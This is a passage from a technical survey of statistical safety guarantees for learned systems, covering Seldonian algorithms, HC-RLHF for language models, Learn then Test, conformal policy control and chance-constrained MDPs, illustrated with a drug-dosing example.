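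- One of their convex problems has two variables, so the scenario theorem covers it, but its possible solutions have an infinite VC dimension.
- In another example, each case forbids one whole number, and the algorithm answers with the sum of the forbidden numbers plus one. The answer depends on every case, so no small subset can reproduce it. But any answer violates only one possible constraint, which makes the VC dimension 1.

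The dose-level algorithm is also PAC, for the same reason as the second example. Their paper leaves open whether a stable PAC algorithm can lack every form of compression.

They also give a condition that every PAC algorithm must meet. Suppose there is a collection of patients such that, whichever of them the sample contains, the algorithm protects exactly those and gives the rest of the collection a lethal dose. The size of the largest such collection is the algorithm's *dVC dimension*. If the dVC dimension is infinite, the algorithm is not PAC, because for any N there is such a collection of 2N patients. If these patients are all equally likely, a sample of N contains at most half of them, so the solution kills at least half of future patients. A finite dVC dimension does not guarantee that an algorithm is PAC, and they construct a counterexample with a dVC dimension of at most 2.

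Their practical example is a path between two points that must avoid a barrier at a random angle. An algorithm that takes the shortest path around all the sampled barriers has an infinite dVC dimension, so no sample size gives it a guarantee for every distribution. If the path has to be a parabola, it may be longer, but one sampled barrier determines it, so the algorithm is PAC with a compression size of 1.

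For neural networks, the most promising approach is to measure compression after training instead of proving a limit on it beforehand. In *Learning by Compression*, Garatti and Campi (2026) count the number k of cases that are either in the compressed set or failures outside it. They cite an earlier procedure that turns any learning algorithm into a suitable compression scheme. For example, a developer could train on ten cases, then repeatedly add the remaining case that the system handles worst and retrain, until no remaining case gets a lethal dose. The cases used for training are then the compressed set.

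Their new theorem bounds the failure probability by k/N plus a margin of order 1/√N, whatever k is. For a million cases, this margin is on the order of 0.001, ten times the dosing system's limit. An older formula they quote gives a tighter bound for small k, because its margin then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. With a million cases and δ = 0.05, it gives p ≤ 0.0001 if k is at most 23.

A large network would probably need far more than 23 cases to learn to dose patients safely. Garatti and Campi prove that, for δ below one half, no valid bound based on k alone can be smaller than k/N. If the procedure selects 10,000 cases out of a million, the bound on p is therefore at least 0.01, even if the network's true catastrophe probability is far lower. Bringing k/N below 0.0001 with 10,000 selected cases would take more than 100 million cases in total.

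## Testing a finished model before release

If the training data give no useful bound for a neural network, a developer can set some cases aside before training and test the finished network on them. This test treats the network as a single system fixed in advance, however many parameters it has. At δ = 0.05, about 30,000 held-out cases without a lethal dose are enough to show that p ≤ 0.0001. Showing the same from failure-free training data would take on the order of 92 million cases, even for a class with a VC dimension of only 1,000.

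### The Seldonian design

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, made such a test the basis of a general framework. They call a learning algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if

Pr(g(a(S)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here S is the data, a(S) is the system the algorithm returns, and g measures how far a system is over its limit. For the dosing system, g = p − 0.0001. The condition applies to the algorithm because a particular system either meets the limit or does not, and only the draw of the data is random.

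*A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass), gives a basic version:

1. Split the data at random into candidate data and safety data.
2. Use the candidate data to choose one system, the candidate.
3. Use the safety data to compute an upper bound on the candidate's g that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

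The guarantee does not depend on how step 2 works. The safety data are a fresh random sample that had no influence on the candidate, so a bound for a single system applies to it and fails with probability at most δ. If the candidate breaks its limit, the algorithm can return it only when the bound fails. This holds for any class of models, regardless of VC dimension, convexity or number of parameters, but it requires the safety cases to be independent and to come from the same distribution as future patients. UMass' *Seldonian ML*, a toolkit for building such algorithms, links to machine-checked proofs of their guarantees.

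Step 2 determines how often the algorithm returns anything. A candidate chosen only for its small ordinary loss will often fail the test, so the tutorial restricts the choice to systems predicted to pass, based on running the test on the candidate data. This prediction tends to be too optimistic because the choice favours systems that happened to look safe on those data. The tutorial therefore doubles the margin for error at this stage, which it calls a hack.

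The design is more general than PACC learning but lacks its guarantee of near-optimality. Even an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" is Seldonian. The design also needs a fallback for when it finds no solution, and Thomas and colleagues say that it suits problems where another method is already in use. In a hospital, for example, the pharmacist could continue to choose the doses.

δ limits how often the procedure releases an unsafe system, but not the share of released systems that are unsafe. Suppose every candidate a developer trains has a catastrophe probability just above the limit. At δ = 0.05, up to 5% of them pass the test, and every system the developer releases is unsafe.

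In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), the published version of this work, Thomas and colleagues tested the design on insulin dosing in simulated type 1 diabetes. The Seldonian algorithm could replace a patient's existing dosing rule only if it was confident that low blood sugar would not become more prevalent. Over 200 trials, it never returned a rule that made low blood sugar more prevalent, and it found better rules with one to five months of data. The zero-failure bound therefore puts its failure rate at no more than 1.5%, with 95% confidence. A standard algorithm often returned rules that made low blood sugar more prevalent, although its objective penalized low blood sugar. The standard algorithm lacked both the constraint and the final test, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

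### From Safe RLHF to HC-RLHF

Researchers have since applied the design to language models. Developers usually train these models to behave as people want through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers with a high predicted reward. A single preference has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict when a user asks for help with a crime.

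In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. These annotators agreed with each other more often than annotators who gave one overall preference. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a *cost model* on the harm judgments, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for harmless ones. They originally wanted to maximize reward while keeping every answer's cost at or below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead and enforced the limit with a multiplier. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, as judged by human annotators.

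Safe RLHF has no final test. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added one and called the result HC-RLHF. It also trains separate reward and cost models, but makes the constraint during training deliberately pessimistic:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit on average cost. The factor K includes twice the margin that the final test will need, plus four times the corresponding margin for a training batch. After training, the algorithm computes an upper bound on average cost from held-out prompts, and it returns the model only if the bound is within the limit.

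Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. They used GPT-4o mini to compare the answers of HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF models on 100 new prompts:

| Base model and criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
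| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

One experiment checked the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model, with 1,000 training prompts, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 candidates passed the test and met the limit on a large held-out data set. Thirty successes are barely enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below the permitted 10%. That calculation assumes independent trials, but these trials resampled the same data. Because every candidate was safe, the experiment also did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

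In a further experiment, Chittepu and colleagues used LLaMA3.2-3B with 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts. HC-RLHF met all five limits they tried, from 0 down to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. They ran each setting once, so the results give little evidence of how often either method fails.

### A bound on a learned score

HC-RLHF limits the expected cost with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the data. It does not limit the probability of a harmful answer, although *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) could suggest that it does, because it describes HC-RLHF as replacing the constraint on expected cost with a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee.

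The cost is the output of a model that makes mistakes. In Safe RLHF, the cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified about 86% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe. Testing on more prompts would give a more precise estimate of its average score, but would not correct its errors. HC-RLHF also uses the same cost model for training and the final test. Training can therefore favour harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe, and the test will score them as safe too, even on new prompts.

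A cost limit of zero in HC-RLHF has no fixed meaning in terms of harm unless someone checks the scores against labelled answers. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, so adding 10 to every cost would leave the differences between answers unchanged, and the model would fit the comparisons equally well. Safe RLHF also trained its cost model on safe and unsafe labels, which set zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

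### How safe answers offset harmful ones

Even a perfect cost model would leave the problem of averaging. Suppose 99% of a model's answers have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of +50. The average is

0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 50 = −0.49,

which meets a limit of zero. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the upper bound is typically about −0.39, so the model is very likely to pass. If a cost of +50 stands for a catastrophe, its catastrophe probability is 0.01, a hundred times the dosing system's limit. Making the harmless answers even more harmless would lower the average further without preventing a single catastrophe.

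Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They started from a language model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer. When they trained it with every negative cost counted as zero, so safe answers could no longer offset harmful ones, the number of unsafe answers fell. In the example above, this change raises the average from −0.49 to +0.5, and only a model with no harmful answers could meet a limit of zero.

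Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs instead. Their ideal is *first-order stochastic dominance*, which means that the new model exceeds any given cost no more often than a reference model does. This would rule out offsetting, but they train with a looser constraint. It ranks each model's costs from lowest to highest, compares the two lists at each rank, and adds up only the improvements. If every answer from the reference model costs 0, a new model whose answers cost −1 in 99% of cases and +50 in 1% scores an improvement of 0.99, because the costly answers subtract nothing. The researchers note that their measure does not by itself certify dominance, and they also offer a version that gives more weight to the highest costs. With all the weight on the worst 1% of answers, the new model in this example would score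 no improvement.

The catastrophe indicator avoids offsetting without any such adjustment. It is never negative, so an acceptable answer contributes 0 and cannot cancel a catastrophe.

### When the t-test misses rare costs

HC-RLHF computes its upper bound with Student's t-test, which adds a margin to the sample average:

sample average + t × s/√n.

Here s is the sample standard deviation, and t is about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large n. Like adding two standard deviations, this bound assumes a bell curve and can fail when the sample contains none of the rare, severe cases.

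Suppose one answer in 1,000 costs 2,000 and all the others cost −1. The true average is about +1, so the model exceeds a limit of zero. A test on 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no costly answers. Then every observed cost is −1, the standard deviation is zero, and the upper bound is −1. The unsafe model therefore passes 37% of the time, although δ was set to allow at most 5%. In practice, harmless answers differ in cost, so the standard deviation would not be zero, but it would reflect only the differences among harmless answers.

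With the same 1,000 observations, the zero-failure upper bound on the probability of a costly answer is 0.003. At that probability, the average cost would be about +5, so the model does not pass. If the other answers are known to cost −1, about 6,000 prompts without a costly answer would be enough to show that the average cost is at most zero.

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if it rests on "reasonable but false assumptions" such as a normal distribution. They defend the t-test because exact bounds can require impractical amounts of data and medical researchers routinely use the test. This is a fair defence for ordinary loss, where no single case can matter much, but not for a cost that consists mainly of rare catastrophes. A catastrophe with a probability of 0.0002 per prompt would be absent from HC-RLHF's 4,000 test prompts about 45% of the time. If reviewers found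 no catastrophe in those prompts, the zero-failure bound would support only p ≤ 0.00058 at δ = 0.1.

### Testing several candidates

Developers rarely train just one model. If they test k candidates on the same held-out cases, they have to divide δ among them, as with a list of candidates in training, and the zero-failure bound becomes

p ≤ ln(k/δ)/n.

Showing that p ≤ 0.0001 at δ = 0.05 takes 53,000 cases with ten candidates and 76,000 with a hundred. The number of candidates, k, must include those that failed, so reporting only the successful one and using k = 1 gives an invalid bound.

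Reusing test data after looking at the failures is more dangerous. Suppose the system gives lethal doses to three of 53,000 test patients, and the developer adds a rule that corrects the dose for only those three records. The repaired system is certain to pass the same test, but its catastrophe probability has hardly changed. Counting the repaired system as the second of ten planned candidates does not help, because ln(k/δ) assumes that the developer could have listed all k candidates before seeing the test cases. That would still be possible if the developer learned only that a candidate had failed, since they could have decided in advance what to try after each failure, but it is impossible once they use knowledge of which patients received lethal doses.

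A fresh test set solves that problem, but the chance of a false pass still grows with each attempt. If ten unsafe candidates are each tested on new data at δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40%. A developer who does not know how many attempts they will need can set δ to 0.025 for the first test, 0.0125 for the second, and keep halving it, so that the total never exceeds 0.05. The first test then requires 36,900 cases, and each later one requires about 6,900 more than the one before.

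### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) covers the common case where the candidates are different settings of one trained model. For the dosing system, these could be 100 thresholds for the screen that decides which patients a pharmacist should see. For each setting, the method tests the hypothesis that the average loss exceeds α. It calculates a *p-value*, a measure of how surprising the test results would be if that hypothesis were true. If the loss is the catastrophe indicator and the n test cases contain no failure, the p-value is (1 − α)ⁿ, the same probability as in the zero-failure bound.

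The simplest rule certifies every setting with a p-value of at most δ/N, where N is the number of settings. With 100 thresholds, this requires the 76,000 cases calculated above. *Fixed-sequence testing* needs only 30,000. The developer orders the settings before seeing the test data, usually from the safest to the most permissive, then tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first that fails. An unsafe setting can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The order affects how many settings pass, but not whether the guarantee holds. If the first setting fails, the method certifies nothing, even if later ones are safe.

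With probability at least 1 − δ, all the certified settings meet the limit simultaneously. The developer can therefore choose any of them, even by using the same data to find the one with the smallest ordinary loss. If no setting passes, the method abstains, much like a Seldonian algorithm that returns "No Solution Found". For losses without a known range, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the bell-curve approximation, which has the same weakness as the t-test.

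### Conformal Policy Control

Testing a new dosing system normally requires giving the doses it chooses. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) instead uses data from an existing safe system. Both systems must choose doses at random with known probabilities, and any dose possible under one must be possible under the other.

The method limits how many times more likely the new system may be than the safe one to choose an action. Suppose that for some patient the safe system gives 12 milligrams with probability 0.01 and the new one with probability 0.30. With a ratio limit of β = 5, the method cuts 0.30 to 0.05 and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. As β increases, the resulting system goes from being close to the safe one to being almost the same as the new one.

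The method chooses β by starting with a small value and increasing it step by step. At each step, it uses the safe system's records to estimate the average loss, giving more weight to actions the new system would take more often. The estimate also includes one imaginary future case with the worst possible loss. The method stops increasing β before the estimate exceeds α.

If all n records have the same weight and none contains a lethal dose, the imaginary case contributes 1/(n + 1), so 9,999 records are enough for α = 0.0001. This is about a third of the 30,000 cases that the zero-failure bound requires at δ = 0.05. The advantage disappears as the new system's actions differ more from the old one's. If the new system would take some actions ten times as often as the old one, the imaginary case can have a weight of ten, and the method needs about 100,000 records.

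Fewer cases are enough at equal weights because the guarantee is weaker. It limits the average loss over all the calibration data sets the developer might have drawn. Suppose 99% of these data sets lead to a system that never kills anyone, and 1% lead to a system that kills one patient in 100. The average catastrophe probability is 0.0001, so the guarantee holds for a limit of 0.0001, but a developer who drew one of the bad data sets releases a system at 100 times that limit.

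| Method | What it limits | How the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Seldonian algorithm with an exact bound | Average loss of one finished system | With probability at least 1 − δ |
| HC-RLHF | Average learned cost of one language model | With probability about 1 − δ, if the bell-curve assumption is adequate |
| Learn then Test, for losses with a known range | Average loss of every certified setting | With probability at least 1 − δ for all of them together |
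| Conformal Policy Control | Average loss of the adjusted system | On average over calibration data, up to a stability term |

A bound on the average of p also implies a looser bound that holds with high probability. If p averages at most 0.0001 over the possible data sets, it can exceed 0.002 in at most 5% of them, because otherwise the average would be higher. To ensure p ≤ 0.0001 with 95% confidence this way, the developer would need to set α to 0.000005, which takes 20 times as many records.

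The stability term can matter even more at such limits. Under the theorem, the average of the catastrophe indicator can exceed α by roughly the average relative change in β when one calibration record is replaced. Keeping the excess below 0.0001 requires an average change of less than 0.01%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which require too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice.

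Prinster and colleagues used much looser limits in their experiments. One experiment allowed constraint violations in 20% of cases. Another searched for improved sequences resembling biological molecules. Without control, the share of unusable proposals rose above 80%, and limits somewhat above 60% gave better results than no limit. They also compared a related method with Learn then Test on medical question answering, where the loss was the share of retained claims that were false. The related method kept more of the true claims at the same nominal limit. They say Learn then Test is cautious because it provides a high-probability guarantee, which their method does not.

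## Catastrophe over many decisions

A held-out test limits the catastrophe probability of a single case, but a released system handles many cases. If they are independent and each has catastrophe probability p, the chance of at least one catastrophe in N cases is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN).

At the dosing system's limit of 0.0001 per patient, the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 63% after 10,000 patients. A hospital network that doses 200,000 people a year treats that many in 18 days.

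Suppose the network wants at most a 1% chance of any lethal dose among a million patients. Then p can be at most about 10⁻⁸. By the zero-failure bound with δ = 0.05, showing this takes about 300 million cases without a lethal dose, which is 1,500 years' worth of the network's patients. Testing whole runs of a million patients instead of single cases gives the same total, because showing that a run has at most a 1% chance of containing a lethal dose takes about 300 runs without one.

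The 63% figure assumes that cases are independent. Suppose instead that a database fault makes every dose lethal on one day in 10,000, and no dose is lethal on any other day. The catastrophe probability per case is still 0.0001. Over ten days with 1,000 patients each, the chance of at least one death falls to about 0.1%, but all 1,000 patients die on a day with the fault. However the cases depend on one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at most pN, so p = 10⁻⁸ is always small enough for the network's goal.

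### When one decision affects the next

When a patient takes the drug for a month, each day's dose affects the patient's condition the next day. The standard model for such problems is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the system observes a state (here, the patient's condition), takes an action (the day's dose) and receives a reward. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Rewards t steps ahead usually count γ^t times as much as immediate ones, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. If each reward is at most 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ).

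Suppose each dose also does some damage to the kidneys, and the patient dies if the total damage exceeds a budget. A *constrained* Markov decision process limits the expected total damage. This limit is easy to work with mathematically because the expected total is the sum of the expected daily amounts. Each daily amount is the sum, over all combinations of state and action, of the damage from that combination times the probability that the policy produces it that day. The constraint is therefore linear in these probabilities, and if the transition probabilities are known, linear programming finds the best policy.

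A limit on the probability of death does not split up this way. Suppose a treatment lasts two days, each bad day does one unit of damage, and more than one unit in total is fatal. Under one policy, half of the patients have two bad days and the rest have none. Under another, every patient has exactly one bad day, half of them on the first day and half on the second. Expected damage is half a unit on each day under both policies, but half of the patients die under the first policy and none die under the second.

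One way around this is to impose an expected-cost constraint strict enough to imply the probability limit. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) bounds the reward this loses. For time steps 0 to T, the constraint requires the expected share of time in safe states to be at least 1 − α/(T + 1). If the policy class is rich enough, the best reward under this constraint is at most λαT/(T + 1) below the best reward under the probability limit, where λ is the constraint's multiplier. A small α does not guarantee a small loss, because λ measures how hard the constraint is to satisfy and may grow as α shrinks.

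### The remaining budget as part of the state

If a catastrophe can happen only once in a treatment, at an identifiable step, the expected number of catastrophes equals the probability of one, so that probability can again be computed as a sum over steps. Accumulated damage is harder to handle because the current state does not show how much of the damage budget the patient has left. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, therefore add the remaining budget to the state.

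Let q(s, b, h) be the probability that a patient in state s at step h, with remaining budget b, will eventually exceed the budget. If the policy takes action a, then

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b′, h + 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and b′ is the budget left after subtracting the cost of this step. At the final step, q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. A computer can start there and work backwards.

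For example, suppose a treatment lasts three days, and on each day the patient's kidneys are either normal or impaired. The budget is one unit and each impaired day uses one unit, so a second impaired day is fatal. The patient starts with normal kidneys. On the standard dose, normal kidneys become impaired by the next day with probability 0.1, and impaired kidneys stay impaired with probability 0.5. A patient who is impaired on day two has no budget left and dies with probability 0.5. A patient who is normal on day two cannot have two impaired days. The overall probability of death is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.05. Suppose a gentler dose reduces the probability of staying impaired to 0.1. A policy that switches to this dose once the budget is gone lowers the probability of death to 0.01 and keeps most patients on the standard dose throughout.

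Lu and Yi round costs to keep the table finite, because their costs are discounted and can take any value from 0 to 1. They round the initial budget down and every cost up, so rounding can make a safe policy look unsafe but never the reverse. They also set aside a small allowance for costs after the final step.

### Plausible models and unresolved cases

The recursion requires the transition probabilities P, which the developer has to estimate. Lu and Yi draw n next states for every combination of state and action. They keep every set of transition probabilities that fits the observed frequencies well enough, using the same measure of fit as the kl inequality. At each step of the recursion, they use the probabilities among those kept that make a violation most likely, which gives an upper bound on the violation probability.

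This also allows for transitions that are missing from the sample by chance. In one experiment, the method assumes that a transition never seen in 1,500 draws could have a probability of up to about 2%. If the transition is still unseen after 5,000 draws, this limit falls to about 0.7%.

The bounds hold for every policy at once because they are based on the transition probabilities rather than on tests of particular policies. There are about 10¹²³ ways to assign one of five actions to each of 176 states, but Lu and Yi need plausible sets for only the 880 state-action pairs. They can reuse these sets for any policy, even one they choose after seeing the data.

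The algorithm selects the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose upper bound is below the limit by a small margin. If no policy qualifies, it returns "UNRESOLVED". A safe policy may still exist in that case, as it may when a Seldonian algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

### How many samples this takes

Lu and Yi prove that, with high probability, the algorithm returns a policy that meets the limit α exactly. Its reward is within ε of the best policy whose violation probability under the rounded test is at most α − ρ, apart from any error in the planning step. The *safety margin* ρ measures how close to the limit the comparison policy may be. Apart from logarithmic factors, and with a fixed cap on the number of possible next states, the total number of samples is of the order of

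SA × [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)],

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The first term is the cost of estimating rewards and the second is the cost of certifying safety near the limit.

For a dosing problem with 880 combinations of state and action, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the reward term is about 88 million. With a limit of 0.0001 and ρ = 0.00005, the safety term is about 3.5 trillion. An earlier method by the same researchers and Chenye Wu had a safety term larger by a factor of S/(1 − γ)³, which is 176,000 here.

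Lu and Yi also prove a lower bound with the same two terms, so no algorithm can do substantially better on every problem of this kind. But the problems they construct to prove the safety term have limits above 22%, so the bound does not show that a limit of 0.0001 needs trillions of samples. The proof of the upper bound uses Pinsker's inequality, a general form of the simplification that turns the kl inequality into Hoeffding's. For a single fixed system, that simplification raised the required sample size 5,000-fold at this limit. A sharper analysis for rare violations might give a much smaller sample size here too.

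The theorem assumes that each action can lead to only a few possible next states, and that the developer knows a cap on their number. A patient's condition after a dose can vary in far more ways, unless the developer describes it very coarsely. The theorem also assumes a planner that can find the best certified policy. Lu and Yi show that exact planning is NP-hard for policies that do not randomize, even if the transitions are known and involve no chance. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem, in which one picks the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Choosing an item adds its value to the reward and subtracts its weight from the safety budget.

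### Experiments on a power grid and a toy problem

Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated power grid with 14 connection points and one battery, which can charge, discharge or stay idle. They measured safety by the overload on the power lines and allowed its discounted total to exceed 0.30 in at most 15% of runs. The algorithm chose among 145 policies, and Lu and Yi repeated the experiment 60 times at each sample size.

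With up to 1,000 samples for each combination of state and action, every trial was unresolved. With 1,500, the algorithm returned a policy in 59 of the 60 trials. With 5,000 (4.4 million samples in total), it always found the best policy that meets the limit, with a reward of 4.464. All 599 policies returned across the sample sizes met the limit. This is weak evidence about how often the method would accept an unsafe policy, because two policies accounted for most of the 599.

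The comparison baseline limited the expected cost instead. By Markov's inequality, a cost with an average of at most 0.045 exceeds 0.30 with probability at most 0.045/0.30 = 15%, so limiting the average to 0.045 is sufficient. This baseline returned nothing with 10,000 samples per combination and needed 20,000. Even with exact knowledge of the grid, its best reward was 4.455, 0.2% lower than with the probability limit. On this grid, the main benefit of limiting the probability directly was needing fewer samples.

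The gain was larger in a toy problem with eight decisions, each between a safe action and a risky one with a higher reward. The limit on the violation probability was 13%. With eight million samples per combination, the method averaged a reward of 4.400, close to the best possible 4.404, while the expected-cost baseline averaged 3.908.

Lu and Yi also give a second algorithm, which improves a policy directly from simulated runs and then tests it on new ones. In the toy problem, they trained on 168 million runs and tested on 602,267. The estimated violation probability was 12.62%, and the policy passed after allowing for an error margin of 0.175 percentage points. They chose the number of test runs using Hoeffding's inequality. For a limit as small as 0.0001, this would again require far more runs than the zero-failure bound.

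### Counting catastrophes during learning

Lu and Yi assume that any action can be sampled in any state any number of times. This is harmless in a simulator, but not with real patients. In the toy problem, taking 5,000 samples of each state-action combination would produce about 1,150 visits to the bad state, and a single early visit is enough to violate the constraint.

Plaut and colleagues instead count every catastrophe from the first step on. Their payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened so far, so the product of the payoffs over T steps is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The agent never observes these payoffs. It can only ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current case.

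The goal is for the agent's overall chance of survival to approach the mentor's as the number of steps T grows, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero. The total added risk of catastrophe over all T steps must therefore go to zero. Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average loss per step go to zero, which is too weak here because an added risk of 1/T per step meets that requirement but gives about a 63% chance of catastrophe over T steps.

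Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general. If the share of steps on which the agent asks its mentor a question falls to zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. For example, suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes each patient, the numbers are spread evenly, and the range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two drugs carries no risk, while the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to 0.00005 in the middle. Learning which drug is safe in one section doesn't help the agent predict which is safe in any other.

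An agent that chooses drugs for a million patients and asks 1,000 questions learns about no more than 1,000 of the 10,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, and it picks the wrong drug for about 450,000 patients. A wrong choice carries an average death risk of 0.000025, so the expected number of deaths is about 11, and the chance of no deaths is around one in 77,000. Yet each choice carries at most half the risk that the dosing system's limit allows.

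### When the mentor's rule is learnable

The impossibility result relies on mentors whose rules can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by assuming that the mentor's rule belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension and that the cases are not too concentrated on a few points. (For arbitrary sequences of cases, they need a stricter condition, finite *Littlestone dimension*.) Their algorithm has two parts:

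1. It keeps a weight for each candidate rule. At random times it asks the mentor, and it lowers the weights of the rules that would have acted differently. This limits how many mistakes the agent makes.
2. Before acting, it looks for an earlier case that resembles the current one and in which the mentor took the action it now intends to take. If there is none, it asks the mentor. This limits the cost of each mistake.

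Suppose again that one number describes each patient. Ignoring constants and logarithms, over a million patients the agent makes about 100 mistakes and asks roughly 100,000 questions. Each mistake adds a risk of at most about 0.01%, so the total added risk is at most about 1%.

If m numbers describe a case, the total added risk shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2m+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4m+1)/(4m+2)). With ten numbers, the agent asks about 720,000 questions for a million patients, and the bound on the added risk is still about 52%. Reducing that bound to 1% would take 10⁴² patients. The bound falls this slowly, and the agent asks this often, because familiar cases must lie close to every new one, and the number of cases needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

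The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. If a pharmacist gives one lethal dose in 100,000, the chance that none of a million patients receives one is about 0.005%. An agent that is certain to kill someone is therefore only 0.005 percentage points worse by this measure. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their goal becomes trivial for such a mentor, and argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. They also prove a bound of the same order on the sum of the added risks. This bound is more useful for the dosing system because it limits the expected number of additional deaths and remains informative when the pharmacist is imperfect.

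### Do similar cases have similar risks?

The second part of the algorithm depends on *local generalization*. Write μ(x, a) for the probability of avoiding catastrophe with action a in case x, and π(x) for the mentor's action. The assumption is that for some constant L and any two cases x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

In other words, copying what the mentor did in a similar case adds little risk.

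This is plausible for body weight, since a dose that suits someone of 70 kilograms is rarely dangerous for someone of 71, but it fails at sharp thresholds. Suppose a drug is lethal for patients whose kidney function is below 30 and harmless above. The mentor gives it at 30.1 and withholds it at 29.9. Giving the drug at 29.9 because the mentor gave it at 30.1 raises the risk of death from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.2. Patients still closer to the threshold would require an even larger L, and no finite L works for all of them.

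*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar case, in which the cancer risk of a spot on an X-ray rises abruptly above 3 millimetres. The paper responds that a better description of the cases would place spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres far apart. The agent needs only a way to measure how far a new case is from earlier ones, not the description itself. But whoever builds that measure has to know, at least implicitly, where the dangerous thresholds are. The measure also cannot help if the record lacks the decisive fact. If two records list a weight of 154 without a unit, and one weight is in kilograms and the other in pounds, the cases look identical but need very different doses.

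If the record determines whether a dose is lethal, every μ is either 0 or 1. Local generalization then implies that copying a dose that a perfectly safe mentor gave in a case less than 1/L away is never lethal. The learner can therefore avoid lethal doses by copying only from cases that close. Plaut and colleagues show that without local generalization, the learner may have to match the mentor every time, which is impossible to guarantee even for a class with finite VC dimension.

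### Irreversible decisions

Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could also earn high reward if its actions permanently change its situation and it has only one attempt. The difficulty is what they and Liévano-Karim call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot find out which is which without trying one. Some earlier theories avoid the problem by judging an agent only on how well it does in the situation it has reached. An agent in Hell then counts as successful because nothing it does makes any difference.

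The follow-up paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and then acts independently. It proves that the same kind of algorithm works without modification. The payoffs in the catastrophe problem can represent the probabilities of reaching particular states. If the agent's total added risk is small for every such choice of payoffs, the agent is likely to visit much the same states as the mentor and so earn a similar reward. The lost reward is at most about T times the total added risk, so the average loss per step goes to zero.

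Convergence is again very slow when many numbers describe a state. Ignoring constants, with ten numbers and a million steps, the bounds allow the agent to lose about half of the achievable reward and ask for help on about half of the steps. The paper describes its algorithm as not ready for practical use. It also notes that measuring distances perfectly amounts to detecting unfamiliar cases perfectly, which remains a major open problem.

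Two more papers change what the agent does in unfamiliar situations. Liaw and Plaut let it abstain, which they assume is always safe. They prove that if the cases vary widely enough, any algorithm that always acts on the first case can have an infinite expected loss. If all cases are far from familiar ones, no algorithm can learn safely. Their algorithm learns by acting in cases near the familiar ones, where losses stay small if, as they assume, similar cases have similar rewards.

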